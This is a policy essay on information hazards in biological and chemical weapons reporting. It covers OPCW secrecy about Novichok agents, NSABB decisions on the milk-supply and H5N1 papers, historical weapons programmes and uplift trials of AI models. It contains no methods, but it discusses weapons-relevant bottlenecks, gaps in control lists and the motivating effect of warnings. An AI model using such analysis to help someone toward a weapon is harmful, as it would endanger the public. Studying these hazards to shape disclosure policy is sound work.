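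The lack of authoritative information also allowed inaccurate information to circulate. After Salisbury, scientists published computer-based studies of the suspected agents, and the board observed that some of their conclusions seemed inconsistent with what was known about the real chemical. In June 2019, the board heard a presentation of one such study and, according to the published record, then discussed whether such results were valid and how to check them against known agents. The record contains no mention that correcting errors in public could itself help someone, although a correction from this board would be the kind of confirmation that governments had avoided for years.

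Silence about the agents probably kept reliable data scarce, but it also delayed preparations that required some of that data. Governments could have avoided much of this conflict by giving reference data to the OPCW's laboratories and symptom-based advice to hospitals well before 2018, without publishing anything about how to make the agents. Sharing the data would have risked a leak, but it would have been far less risky than publication, and the one state that certainly knew the secret could have learned little from it.

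The public list did not cover every related agent. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, the OPCW found an agent that combined features of several listed chemicals but was not itself on the list. Anyone trying to evade a published control list can see which chemicals it leaves out. There is no evidence that the poisoners chose this agent because it was unlisted, and they may have had it for years. It was still illegal, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not.

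### AI-designed chemicals

AI is the board's latest difficult subject. Concern about it grew after researchers showed in 2022 that a drug-design model could generate toxic molecules. According to the OPCW (2025), the Director-General followed the board's advice and set up a temporary working group on AI, which began work in January 2025. A later OPCW presentation (2026) listed "risks and indicators of misuse" among the subjects the group had to assess. It also listed reports from each of the group's three meetings.

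The group published its conclusions in March as the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that tools that speed up legitimate chemistry could also help someone design harmful chemicals faster and with less specialised expertise. It paid particular attention to the combination of AI with automated laboratories, which could reduce the need for tacit knowledge and change the signs by which inspectors recognise weapons work. The group concentrated on developments directly relevant to the OPCW and its members rather than speculative possibilities, so its summary is a better guide to priorities than the Trieste report.

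This message is less reassuring than the board's 2012 view of chemical databases. It carries a mild attention hazard, since readers learn from it that automation may reduce the need for skill that has held others back. But the executive summary names no toxic chemical and describes no way of making one, and governments need the warning to decide what to monitor.

The group's executive summary proposes developing indicators of AI misuse and sharing them with states parties. Such indicators would help a regulator notice a suspicious project, but the people running the project could also use them to learn what to hide. A list of indicators is therefore less useful if it leaks, and a list sent to 193 governments probably would. A partial solution is to publish general indicators, such as a mismatch between a customer's stated business and its requests, and give the specific thresholds only to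 those who apply them. The summary does not discuss this trade-off or state a policy on how much hazardous detail the group would print.

### What a BWC body could copy

Some of the OPCW's openness follows from duties that the BWC doesn't have, most clearly those tied to its control list. Companies can't declare a chemical, and customs officers can't stop it, unless they know what it is. The OPCW's handbook for this purpose covered 1,329 chemicals by 2009, and companies could get it online. Once governments decided to control Novichoks in this way, they had to define them publicly. The BWC bans weapons by their purpose and has no such list, so a BWC report would seldom need to name a particular agent for legal reasons.

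Inspectors create a different pressure because they need reference data to do their work, but the data can go to them and to approved laboratories without going to the public. Even this limited sharing can fail for political reasons. In 2012, the board complained that laboratories received newly checked data immediately, while inspectors could not use it until the Executive Council approved it. The BWC has no inspectors, so it has one less reason to collect dangerous detail.

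The OPCW's secretariat, however, makes it easier to withhold sensitive findings. It can classify a report, release a summary and still get the full findings to the people who need them. The BWC has a small support office with no comparable system for handling secrets. Its Advisory Mechanism would therefore be under less pressure than the OPCW to publish specifics, but if it left a passage out of a report, it would have no laboratories or inspectors to send it to.

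## How national advisory boards have decided what to publish

National governments have their own boards for judging hazardous research, and the best documented is the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). A National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed the idea. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, recommended that scientists do most of the checking themselves, with guidance from a national board.

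The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in March 2004, and its first meeting was due on 30 June 2005, according to *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005). The law now requires the health secretary to have such a board (Counsel Stack, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*). It can have up to 25 voting members, the same maximum as the BWC's proposed Reporting Committee. In 2012 the voting members included a retired judge and a retired general as well as microbiologists, and officials from the FBI, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies sat alongside them.

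The US biosecurity advisory board has little formal power. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* describes it as working at the government's request. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can pass the board's nonbinding advice on a paper to the authors and the journal.

### The milk-supply paper

Two days before that first meeting, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a paper that HHS had asked it to withdraw. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had modelled the health and economic losses if terrorists put a toxin into the American milk supply. Their paper, the food-supply study that Shapiro and Siegel discussed, is the closest American precedent for a treaty report because Wein and Liu used existing information, rather than doing an experiment, to work out where a system was weak and recommend protections.

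Stewart Simonson, the HHS official responsible for emergency preparedness, called the paper a "road map for terrorists". According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, he objected that it gave too much detail about vulnerable parts of the supply system. After publication, an HHS spokesman said that his department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences if the worst happened.

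Bruce Alberts, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended the decision in an editorial. He argued that terrorists would learn nothing important from the paper that they could not already find on the internet. He also saw a benefit in alerting the public and state governments, because many federal guidelines for protecting food were voluntary and not everyone followed them. Wein told Check that neither industry nor government had perceptibly shifted its focus from food safety to deliberate attack.

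Alberts's first argument is weaker because it overlooks the aggregation problem. Wein and Liu had calculated how the parts of the system worked together, which a reader could not look up. Alberts's second argument is stronger because voluntary guidelines depend on thousands of people believing that the threat is real, and a confidential memo to officials would not reach them.

HHS had also missed an earlier chance to object. After the briefings that Shapiro and Siegel mention, an HHS official asked for the paper. Wein said he sent it and heard nothing back. A treaty body that showed hazardous drafts to governments could avoid this problem by setting a deadline for objections.

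One good result of the delay was that the Academy learned, when the two sides met, that milk processing had improved since 2001. Alberts said publicly that the country might be safer than the paper estimated, and the journal made no substantive changes to the paper. FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2005) reported that some scientists considered the paper's assumptions alarmist and had wanted critics to respond this way all along, by rebutting the paper rather than censoring it.

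Each side may also have been biased by what it would be blamed for. Health officials would answer for an attack that followed publication, but probably not for a dairy that was never warned. A journal gets credit for openness and would rarely have to deal with an attack. A treaty body would answer to governments, so its bias would probably be closer to the health officials'.

### How the board judges a paper

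The dispute showed that journals had no agreed test. Many journals had promised in 2003 to give such papers a special review, and this paper had received one. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that journals and scientists needed "real guidelines", and Alberts suggested that the new board use the paper as a case study.

In 2007, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) published a framework that identified a small class of "dual use research of concern", research that could reasonably be expected to yield something others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) explains how the board then decides whether to recommend publication.

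Reviewers first assess the risks by asking whether the information is new and open to misuse, whether it reveals a weakness in public health preparedness, and how soon someone could misuse it. They also consider whether the public might misunderstand it or the press sensationalise it.

Before considering a paper's benefits, reviewers ask whether the danger is so great that no benefit could justify publication. They reach that conclusion only if misuse would soon cause severe harm to large populations, with no adequate countermeasures, and would be feasible for someone with little skill, ordinary materials and almost no further information. For any other paper, reviewers list the benefits and then judge whether to recommend publishing it unchanged, adding or removing content, delaying it, restricting who receives it, or not communicating it at all.

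An absolute limit differs from the simple model of expected harm, in which a large enough benefit can always outweigh a risk. It is easier to defend in public, but the reviewers still have to decide what counts as "severe" or "soon".

Late in 2012 the board listed four attributes of bird flu research that might justify departing from ordinary publication. This test was designed for experiments and is poorly suited to a report about threats.

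| The board's attribute | A treaty report on threats |
|---|---|
| The research produces a more dangerous strain | No, although the report may describe research that did |
| The harm could come soon | Often, and the report may state this as its main finding |
| Countermeasures are missing or inadequate | Often, since this is a good reason to warn governments |
| Misuse needs little further information and only accessible skills and materials | Seldom, provided that the report contains no methods |

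A treaty report without methods would raise no concern under the first and last of these tests, so a reviewer might well clear it. But the information covered by the middle two would show an attacker which threats are near and undefended, which is an attention hazard. The board's question about weaknesses in preparedness comes closer to covering this hazard, and a treaty body could start with that question.

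### Two bird flu papers

In September 2005, the board received its first request, to review two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus. It concluded that they should be published openly. That decision was easy compared with its hardest case, which came six years later.

In autumn 2011 the government asked the board to review two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread in people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to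 *Nature*.

The board unanimously recommended that both journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. HHS agreed, and NIH announced the advice on 20 December 2011. In a joint article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members called the advice "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences". They feared that someone could use the details to start a pandemic worse than that of 1918, and compared their position with that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s.

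The board's recommendation dealt only with the data hazard. The idea hazard was that H5N1 could be made to spread between mammals, which NIH disclosed in a press statement. The board wanted this known because nobody had been sure it was possible, and governments could now prepare for the possibility that the virus would evolve the same ability naturally.

The journals would consider leaving out the details only if flu researchers and public health laboratories could still get them, so the US government began looking for a secure way to share them. On 20 January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, and the journals held the papers back.

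WHO then called a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The 22 participants included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security and decided that the shortened versions were unworkable. They judged that full publication was better for public health, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review laboratory safety.

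Two Americans, NSABB chair Paul Keim and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, disagreed with full publication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*. Alberts, then the editor of *Science*, had planned to print a shortened version of Fouchier's paper in mid-March. He dropped the plan after the WHO meeting, the Los Angeles Times reported in *WHO on bird flu research* (2012).

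The makeup of the meeting probably affected the result. Two of the participants wanted to publish their own papers, and others worked in the same field. But the countries with outbreaks also had a strong claim to the information. The researchers had obtained their virus samples through a WHO network, and in 2011 WHO's members had agreed, after years of negotiation, that countries supplying viruses should get a share of the benefits. Keeping the results from those countries could have made them less willing to send more samples.

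### Why the board changed its mind

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, in closed session, to review revised versions of both papers. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after he made some scientific clarifications.

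The majority concluded that neither paper would let someone cause harm in the near term, because the viruses described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. One of the researchers had clarified that the modified virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help laboratories watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The majority also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding information they needed to protect themselves.

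The six dissenters concluded that the same paper was "immediately and directly enabling". To them, the modified virus still seemed as dangerous as the original, which was known to be deadly in people. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently, existing surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain in time, and too much attention to the laboratory mutations might distract the people looking for natural ones. Treaty reports carry a similar risk, because a wrong ranking of threats can misdirect the defenders who rely on it.

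Several things had changed since December, so it is hard to know which mattered most. The researchers had rewritten the papers, and board members had heard new data and a classified briefing from security officials. In December, the board could recommend publishing the conclusions and sharing the details only with selected scientists. By March, members had asked about a secure system for sharing the details and learned that officials had not found one. Withholding the details would therefore have meant withholding them from nearly everyone, so a member could have changed her vote without changing her mind about the danger.

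The board later acknowledged that such decisions depend on "informed but subjective judgments". Its own record supports this, since 18 people with the same documents and briefings disagreed about whether a paper was dangerous. A treaty committee that had to reach consensus might not have agreed on any recommendation.

The board published the vote and both sets of reasons, which let outsiders check its thinking. This also showed them, shortly before the two papers came out, which one some biosecurity experts considered more useful for misuse. The health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and the full papers appeared in May and June (CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*).

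### Why selective sharing failed

No organisation existed to run a system of selective access, which would have meant deciding who qualified, checking their credentials, delivering the details securely and dealing with breaches. The WHO participants asked who should do this but found no answer that could work quickly.

The number of readers was another problem. WHO had kept the papers secure among 22 people in one place for two days, but flu surveillance involves laboratories all over the world. At the hypothetical leak rate of 0.5 per cent used earlier, sharing the details with 500 laboratories would have meant about a 92 per cent chance of a leak. Some participants also thought redaction was pointless, since the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. If so, redaction would have kept the details from less skilled readers, but not from the trained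 biologists who could best use them.

The law added to the difficulty. WHO's report mentions the complexity of national and international legislation without naming particular laws, but in the United States freedom-of-information law and export controls were especially awkward. Freedom-of-information law lets anyone request unclassified documents that a federal agency holds, so an agency that ran the system might have had to release the details unless an exemption applied. Classifying the details would have prevented that, but would also have shut out most of the foreign laboratories that needed them. American export rules generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish, but details deliberately held back might lose the exemption, so an American laboratory could have needed a licence to send them abroad.

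The board called the available choice "binary", between open publication and something like classification. Members on both sides of the 12–6 vote agreed that the country urgently needed an option in between. Later schemes for tiered access are attempts to provide one.

### The Dutch export licence

Only the Dutch government had binding legal power in the case. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science* in the United States, because European Union rules control the export of technology that could contribute to biological weapons. Fouchier argued that the rules exempt basic scientific research. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

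Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the principle that such papers need a licence. A district court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question.

Both sides had a reasonable case. Export controls exempt information that is already public, so a government can use them only before a paper is published. But a licensing office is poorly equipped to judge virology, and if many countries required licences, scientists could need permission from several governments for one international paper. The experts on a treaty body could face the same problem. A virologist in an EU country who emailed a draft with hazardous details to the BWC secretariat in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, might have to ask whether that counted as an export.

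### Academies and local committees

The work of the US National Academies is much closer to the Advisory Mechanism's, since their committees write their own assessments. The Federal Advisory Committee Act lets them deliberate in private but normally requires them to publish the final report. If the report contains material exempt from disclosure under the freedom-of-information law, they must publish a shortened version without it. The BWC draft has no equivalent rule. This one would be fairly easy to copy, since it specifies what the committee must do with a sensitive report and guarantees that the public still gets a version of it.

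The Academies' 2018 report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, applied the framework for synthetic biology described earlier and shows how much such a committee may be willing to publish. It ranked capabilities by how usable the technology was, how well it would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and what defenders could do. It also listed bottlenecks and the developments that could remove them. The report comes close to a roadmap, although it contains no protocols and deals with broad classes of work. The Academies evidently judged that governments needed it.

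*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that AI tools could help design fairly simple biological molecules but could not yet design new viruses, partly because they lacked suitable data. This finding carries the same mild hazard as the similar statement from the Trieste meeting.

Germany relies mainly on local review. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, recommended a national commission that researchers would be legally required to consult. Germany instead has a joint committee of its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina. The joint committee helps universities and institutes run their own ethics committees for security-relevant research. These ethics committees advise researchers but can't ban a project or paper.

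Local committees can review a project while it is still easy to change. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity wanted institutions to make most decisions about how to communicate risky research. But committees that work separately may reach different decisions about similar papers, and none of them sees what its papers reveal when combined with papers from elsewhere. An annual treaty report would therefore need a central review even if every study it cited had passed a local one.

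### American policy in 2026

American policy has moved from judging finished papers towards refusing to fund certain experiments. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced the rules that grew out of the bird flu dispute. It bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for example by making it spread more easily, where the consequences for society could be serious. A new review body will examine proposals that might fall under the ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November, and that the American Society for Microbiology thought it would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks.

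The policy explicitly counts information hazards among the possible harms. It also drops the old list of agents and covers the re-creation of any extinct agent, which closes one of the two gaps that the horsepox work exposed. The other gap is privately funded research, which the ban still does not cover, although officials are to explore ways of covering it.

The policy is mostly advisory on publication. Journals "should consider" special procedures for risky papers, and a researcher's plan for reducing risk may include warning a publisher before submitting. The policy bans purely computational work only if it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern, so the ban probably would not cover an analysis like the milk-supply paper or an expert committee's assessment of threats.

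The NSABB has no role in this system, and the policy does not mention it. The board still exists in law, and NIH described it on its website in September 2026. HHS appointed Rachel Levinson to chair it in January 2025, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025). The government could ask the board to review another paper, but the new body now does the routine work.

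That body must report publicly every year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise national security, the security of research, business secrets or personal information. The BWC drafters could adapt this wording, though they would have to replace the national security exception with one that 189 countries could accept, such as an exception for information that would materially help someone develop a biological weapon.

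### What a national board can do that a treaty body can't

In March 2012, American security officials gave the NSABB a classified briefing, with evidence about who might misuse the papers that its members could not get from the papers themselves. A treaty committee could not expect the same help, because its members would come from rival countries and have no common security clearance. No government would tell them what it knew about a weapons programme if one of them might pass the information to that programme. They would have to guess how many attackers there were, even if they could judge how useful a passage would be to one.

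A national board also advises a government that can act on its advice. The United States had funded both bird flu projects and could classify documents, and it is now using its control of research money to stop some experiments before they produce anything to publish. The Advisory Mechanism would have no grants to withdraw, and hazardous research would reach it mostly after publication. It could still usefully invite authors to explain their work in private, as the NSABB did, because one author's clarification helped change the board's view of the danger.

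The NSABB judged papers that other people had written, whereas the BWC draft would leave the Reporting Committee to check its own work. Experts who have spent months identifying a bottleneck may find it hard to see their own paragraph about it as a hazard, or to delete it. A few reviewers who took no part in writing the report could check it better, and they would not need access to any government's secrets. A state with a national board could offer to do the check instead, but other states would suspect it of reading the report early and removing whatever embarrassed it.

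## Whether public warnings have prompted weapons programmes

A public warning about biological weapons is an attention hazard if it might prompt someone to build them. It is hard to show that this has ever happened, because the evidence would have to show that someone acted on the warning, and people who run secret weapons programmes try not to leave records of their reasons. The main possible cases are the programmes run by Japan, the Soviet Union and al-Qaeda in Afghanistan.

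### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

In June 1925, governments signed a protocol in Geneva that banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Zanders (2025) notes in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the Protocol is barely a page long and did not stop states from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who later ran Japan's biological weapons programme, supposedly concluded that a weapon so many governments wanted to ban must be worth having. If he did, the Protocol was an almost pure attention hazard, because it contained no technical information.

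The evidence for the story is thin. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, introduces it with "It is said" and cites no document or witness. Popular writers have since dropped the caveat. For example, TheCollector's *Unit 731* states as fact that Ishii drew inspiration from the Protocol. The oldest official document Tsuneishi knew of about Unit 731, Ishii's main organisation, dates from April 1936, too late to settle what Ishii thought in 1925. Other evidence may have existed, but according to Johnson (2021), in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation*, the army burned almost all the records of the unit's experiments as the war ended.

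Ishii seems to have used other arguments with his superiors. He proposed a research unit in 1930, after two years of study abroad, arguing that Western powers were developing their own programmes (New World Encyclopedia's *Unit 731*). Barrett, in another popular history, writes that Ishii also emphasised cost, since germs and gas were much cheaper than large conventional forces. Because Ishii was trying to win support, these arguments are better evidence of what he thought would persuade the army than of what first interested him. The claim about foreign programmes was at least partly true, since Germany had run a biological sabotage campaign in the First World War and France did sophisticated research after it.

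Japan would probably have had a biological weapons programme even without the 1925 Geneva Protocol. It already had excellent bacteriologists, and from 1932 it controlled territory in north-east China where Shiro Ishii, an ambitious army officer, could experiment on prisoners in secret. At most, the Protocol gave Ishii the idea a few years earlier than he would otherwise have had it.

### The al-Qaeda memo

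The evidence about al-Qaeda is much better. In Kabul in late 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers that a thief had taken from an al-Qaeda office. One held a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to the group's military commander, Muhammad Atef. Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that, despite the danger of these weapons, the group "only became aware of them" because its enemy had "repeatedly" worried in public about how easy they were to make from available materials. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, which quotes the message at length, dates the start of the programme to May 1999.

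Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, and the two of them had the power to start a programme. The message is therefore good evidence that he believed Western warnings had influenced the group. He didn't specify which warnings. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests he was "possibly" referring to William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and described how many people in Washington that much anthrax could kill. But Zawahiri's word "repeatedly" fits years of public comment better than a single broadcast.

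Other accounts put the group's interest earlier. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced it to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American intelligence agencies had known since the early 1990s that bin Laden was seeking chemical and biological weapons. Al-Qaeda escalated its programme after moving to Afghanistan in 1996, according to a second article from the Combating Terrorism Center, which implies that it already had one. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Zawahiri's "only became aware", unless he meant himself and his close associates. He may also have played up the enemy's fear to win Atef's support.

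Al-Qaeda would probably have sought some weapon of mass destruction anyway. Bin Laden called acquiring one a "Muslim religious duty", and Harmouch (2026) dates the ambition to years before the 2001 attacks. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* relies on a manuscript by a purported member of the group's ruling council, who recalled that the leaders wanted a deterrent against the United States and tried for nuclear weapons first. The warnings more plausibly influenced the group's choice of weapon, by making biological weapons look like a cheap alternative. This would still be an attention hazard, because it narrows the search Bostrom described.

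The claim that the weapons were easy to make was apparently what caught Zawahiri's attention, and it turned out to be wrong for his group. A false claim isn't strictly an information hazard, since Bostrom's term covers only true information. An accurate account of the difficulties would have been less encouraging. The WHO committee's remark that re-creating a virus takes little skill carries the same risk as the warnings Zawahiri had heard.

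Al-Qaeda also collected official publications. Reference lists in papers from one of its camps near Kandahar included the UN's 1969 report on chemical and biological weapons. The listing doesn't show that anyone read the report or learned anything from it, but people writing a treaty report should assume that groups like this will find it.

### What the Soviet programme took from the West

Western publications did not start the Soviet programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates it to 1928, when by his account no other country had one and neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy. The Geneva Protocol also came into force that year, but Leitenberg does not connect the two events, and the timing is weak evidence that the Protocol prompted the programme, as in Ishii's case.

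After 1945, open literature helped the Soviet programme a lot. Leitenberg reports that Soviet scientists benefited from two books by a leading figure in the American wartime programme. They also apparently copied technical details of weapons from reports that the US Defense Department had carelessly released in 1962 and 1972. Almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American programme.

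The Soviet Union had plenty of scientists but still gained from knowing what a rival had tried, which is evidence against the view of Lewis and colleagues that capable states learn little from public information. But its sources were an insider's books and engineering reports on weapons, which are far more specific than anything a treaty body would need to publish. The Soviet case is therefore stronger evidence for keeping technical detail out of reports than for keeping quiet about which developments are worrying.

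The Soviet Union may also have reacted to what it thought the United States was hiding. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American weapons research to Soviet intelligence. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that it was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme, which went on to violate the BWC for years.

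Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and senior weapons scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty, although the timing suggests it might have. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Leitenberg's earlier book with Raymond Zilinskas gave more weight to Soviet suspicion. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they thought a false belief that American production was continuing may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax work. Both conclusions could be right if the belief affected the size of the anthrax work but not the decision to have a weapons programme.

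The deception involved no public warning and no true information. If it had any effect, that was because Soviet officials could not check whether a secret programme had ended. The case therefore supports Tucker's argument that secrecy creates suspicion, but it is of little use as evidence about published reports.

### Why programmes failed or moved slowly

Motivated groups have often failed to develop biological weapons, which suggests that starting a programme is easier than succeeding with one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who have both studied the history of weapons programmes, find that poor organisation and a lack of tacit knowledge held programmes back more than a lack of information did. Secrecy makes both problems worse, because managers who keep teams apart to prevent leaks also prevent them from learning from one another.

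Ishii's programme fits this finding fairly well. His network had about 10,000 staff by the end of 1939, and Unit 731 killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. Yet Tsuneishi judges its attacks on Chinese cities military failures, even though the worst killed more than a hundred people. In 1941, Ishii told his superior that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". An attack the following year made more than 10,000 people ill and killed over 1,700. According to Tsuneishi, all of them were Japanese soldiers, and the army's general staff lost confidence in the weapons. Johnson rates the unit's science more highly, arguing that some of its experiments were rigorous and that their results shaped later attacks, but these experiments did not give the army a weapon it could rely on.

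The Soviet programme had far more time and money. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, and after 1972 its purpose was to apply the new techniques of molecular genetics. Yet in 1990 its stockpiles still consisted of genetically unmodified strains. Organisation may explain part of the delay, but the science was also new, and Leitenberg doesn't separate the two causes.

Aum Shinrikyo is the most useful comparison for a treaty body, because it was a private group with money and educated members. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a state. The fullest study of it is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by a team at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the team, said that a trained chemist can largely follow a recipe, but biology requires "a hands-on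 feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). The cult's biological attacks failed, while its chemical attack with sarin in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands.

Fox News' *Study* reports the same study's conclusion that persistence, with time for trial and error, was key to the cult's success with sarin. Bleek also found that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. A determined group can therefore sometimes overcome a lack of tacit knowledge, especially if the authorities leave it alone for several years. A warning that attracts a group to biological weapons could also lead to deaths even if the group never makes one, because a group that fails with germs can switch to another weapon.

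Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme had a first budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. A Pakistani microbiologist travelled to Europe for the group but could not obtain the organism he wanted, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement had only a bachelor's degree. The group abandoned its laboratory when the United States and its allies intervened in Afghanistan in October 2001. The war cut the work short, but lack of skill, money and materials had also hindered it. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies had thought.

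### How a warning can motivate without enabling

Zawahiri's message to Atef supports both sides of this debate. He credited the enemy with drawing his attention to the weapons, but after reading most of a book about them, he wrote that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". The warnings seem to have given him a reason to try, but he knew they had not given him the ability.

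The two effects multiply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20 groups want a weapon of mass destruction, that each has a 10 per cent chance of starting a biological programme, and that each programme has a 1 per cent chance of producing a working weapon. The expected number of working weapons is 0.02. A warning that doubles the chance of starting raises it to 0.04. A roadmap that raises the chance of success to 5 per cent without changing motivation raises it to 0.10, and a document that does both raises it to 0.20.

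In this example the roadmap does more damage than the warning, which is a reason to worry most about revealing bottlenecks and technical detail. But the harm from a warning also depends on how difficult the work is for everyone. If the chance of success were already 5 per cent, the same warning would add 0.10 expected weapons instead of 0.02. The historical record may therefore understate the danger of future warnings if AI models weaken the tacit-knowledge barrier. Only experiments can test whether they do.

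### The readers who did nothing

Historians have only a handful of programmes to study and incomplete evidence about each. Zilinskas wrote that the larger, military part of the Soviet programme "remains unknown to outsiders". Al-Qaeda's internal discussions survive mostly on a computer that Cullison happened to buy, and ArtsJournal (2004) reports that its documents go back only to 1997. Any earlier discussion of biological weapons would be missing, which makes the warnings of the late 1990s look more important than they may have been.

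The bigger problem is that in all these cases someone started a programme. If a thousand hostile people read a warning and one acts on it, historians may learn of that one but will have no record of the other 999. Nobody can then calculate how often warnings lead to programmes, or how many of the same people would have started one without any warning.

The 1990s allow a very rough check because public warnings were unusually prominent then. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American figures and political scientists predicted after Aum's attacks that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. Bleek counts only two known attempts outside governments to make and release airborne biological weapons, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001. Al-Qaeda's unfinished programme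 was a third effort. If public warnings were a strong prompt, there would probably be more known efforts, although some groups may have tried and given up unnoticed.

The people whom warnings protect are just as hard to count. One of the few visible examples comes from China, where the authorities began collecting evidence and taking countermeasures after the attacks of 1940. Tsuneishi writes that when Japanese aircraft attacked Changde the following autumn, the Chinese applied what they had learned and kept casualties in single digits.

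## Experiments on whether text and AI models give people the ability to do harm

Experimenters can count every participant, whereas historians have no record of the people who read a warning about biological weapons and did nothing. Since 2023, several groups have run trials comparing people who attempt biological tasks with an AI model's help to people who have only the internet.

The details in a treaty report matter more if readers can use public text to do biology successfully, either on their own or with help from AI models. The internet-only groups in these experiments are therefore as informative as the groups with AI, because they show what people can do with public text alone.

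### Planning on paper

In the earliest trials, people only wrote plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND, compared 15 teams, some with AI models from the summer of 2023 and some without, and found no significant difference in how workable their attack plans were. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported at most a mild gain in accuracy for biology experts and students who used GPT-4, too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024) cautioned that both studies had considerable limitations. The models tested are now so old that the results are mostly of historical interest.

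*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger planning study of an unnamed model that Amazon was preparing to release. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 139 of its 527 participants worked on biology. They had taken at least one college course in a relevant subject but had no degree in it. Some planned with ordinary web search, some had the model from the start, and others planned without it and then revised their plans with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

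The model gave no "material" uplift in biology, although the experts rated its instruction as expert-level or better in 19 per cent of the assisted plans. To count as material, a gain had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans, so the model could have helped a little without meeting the standard. Only the gain in radiological planning met it, and Amazon added safeguards in that field before releasing the model more widely.

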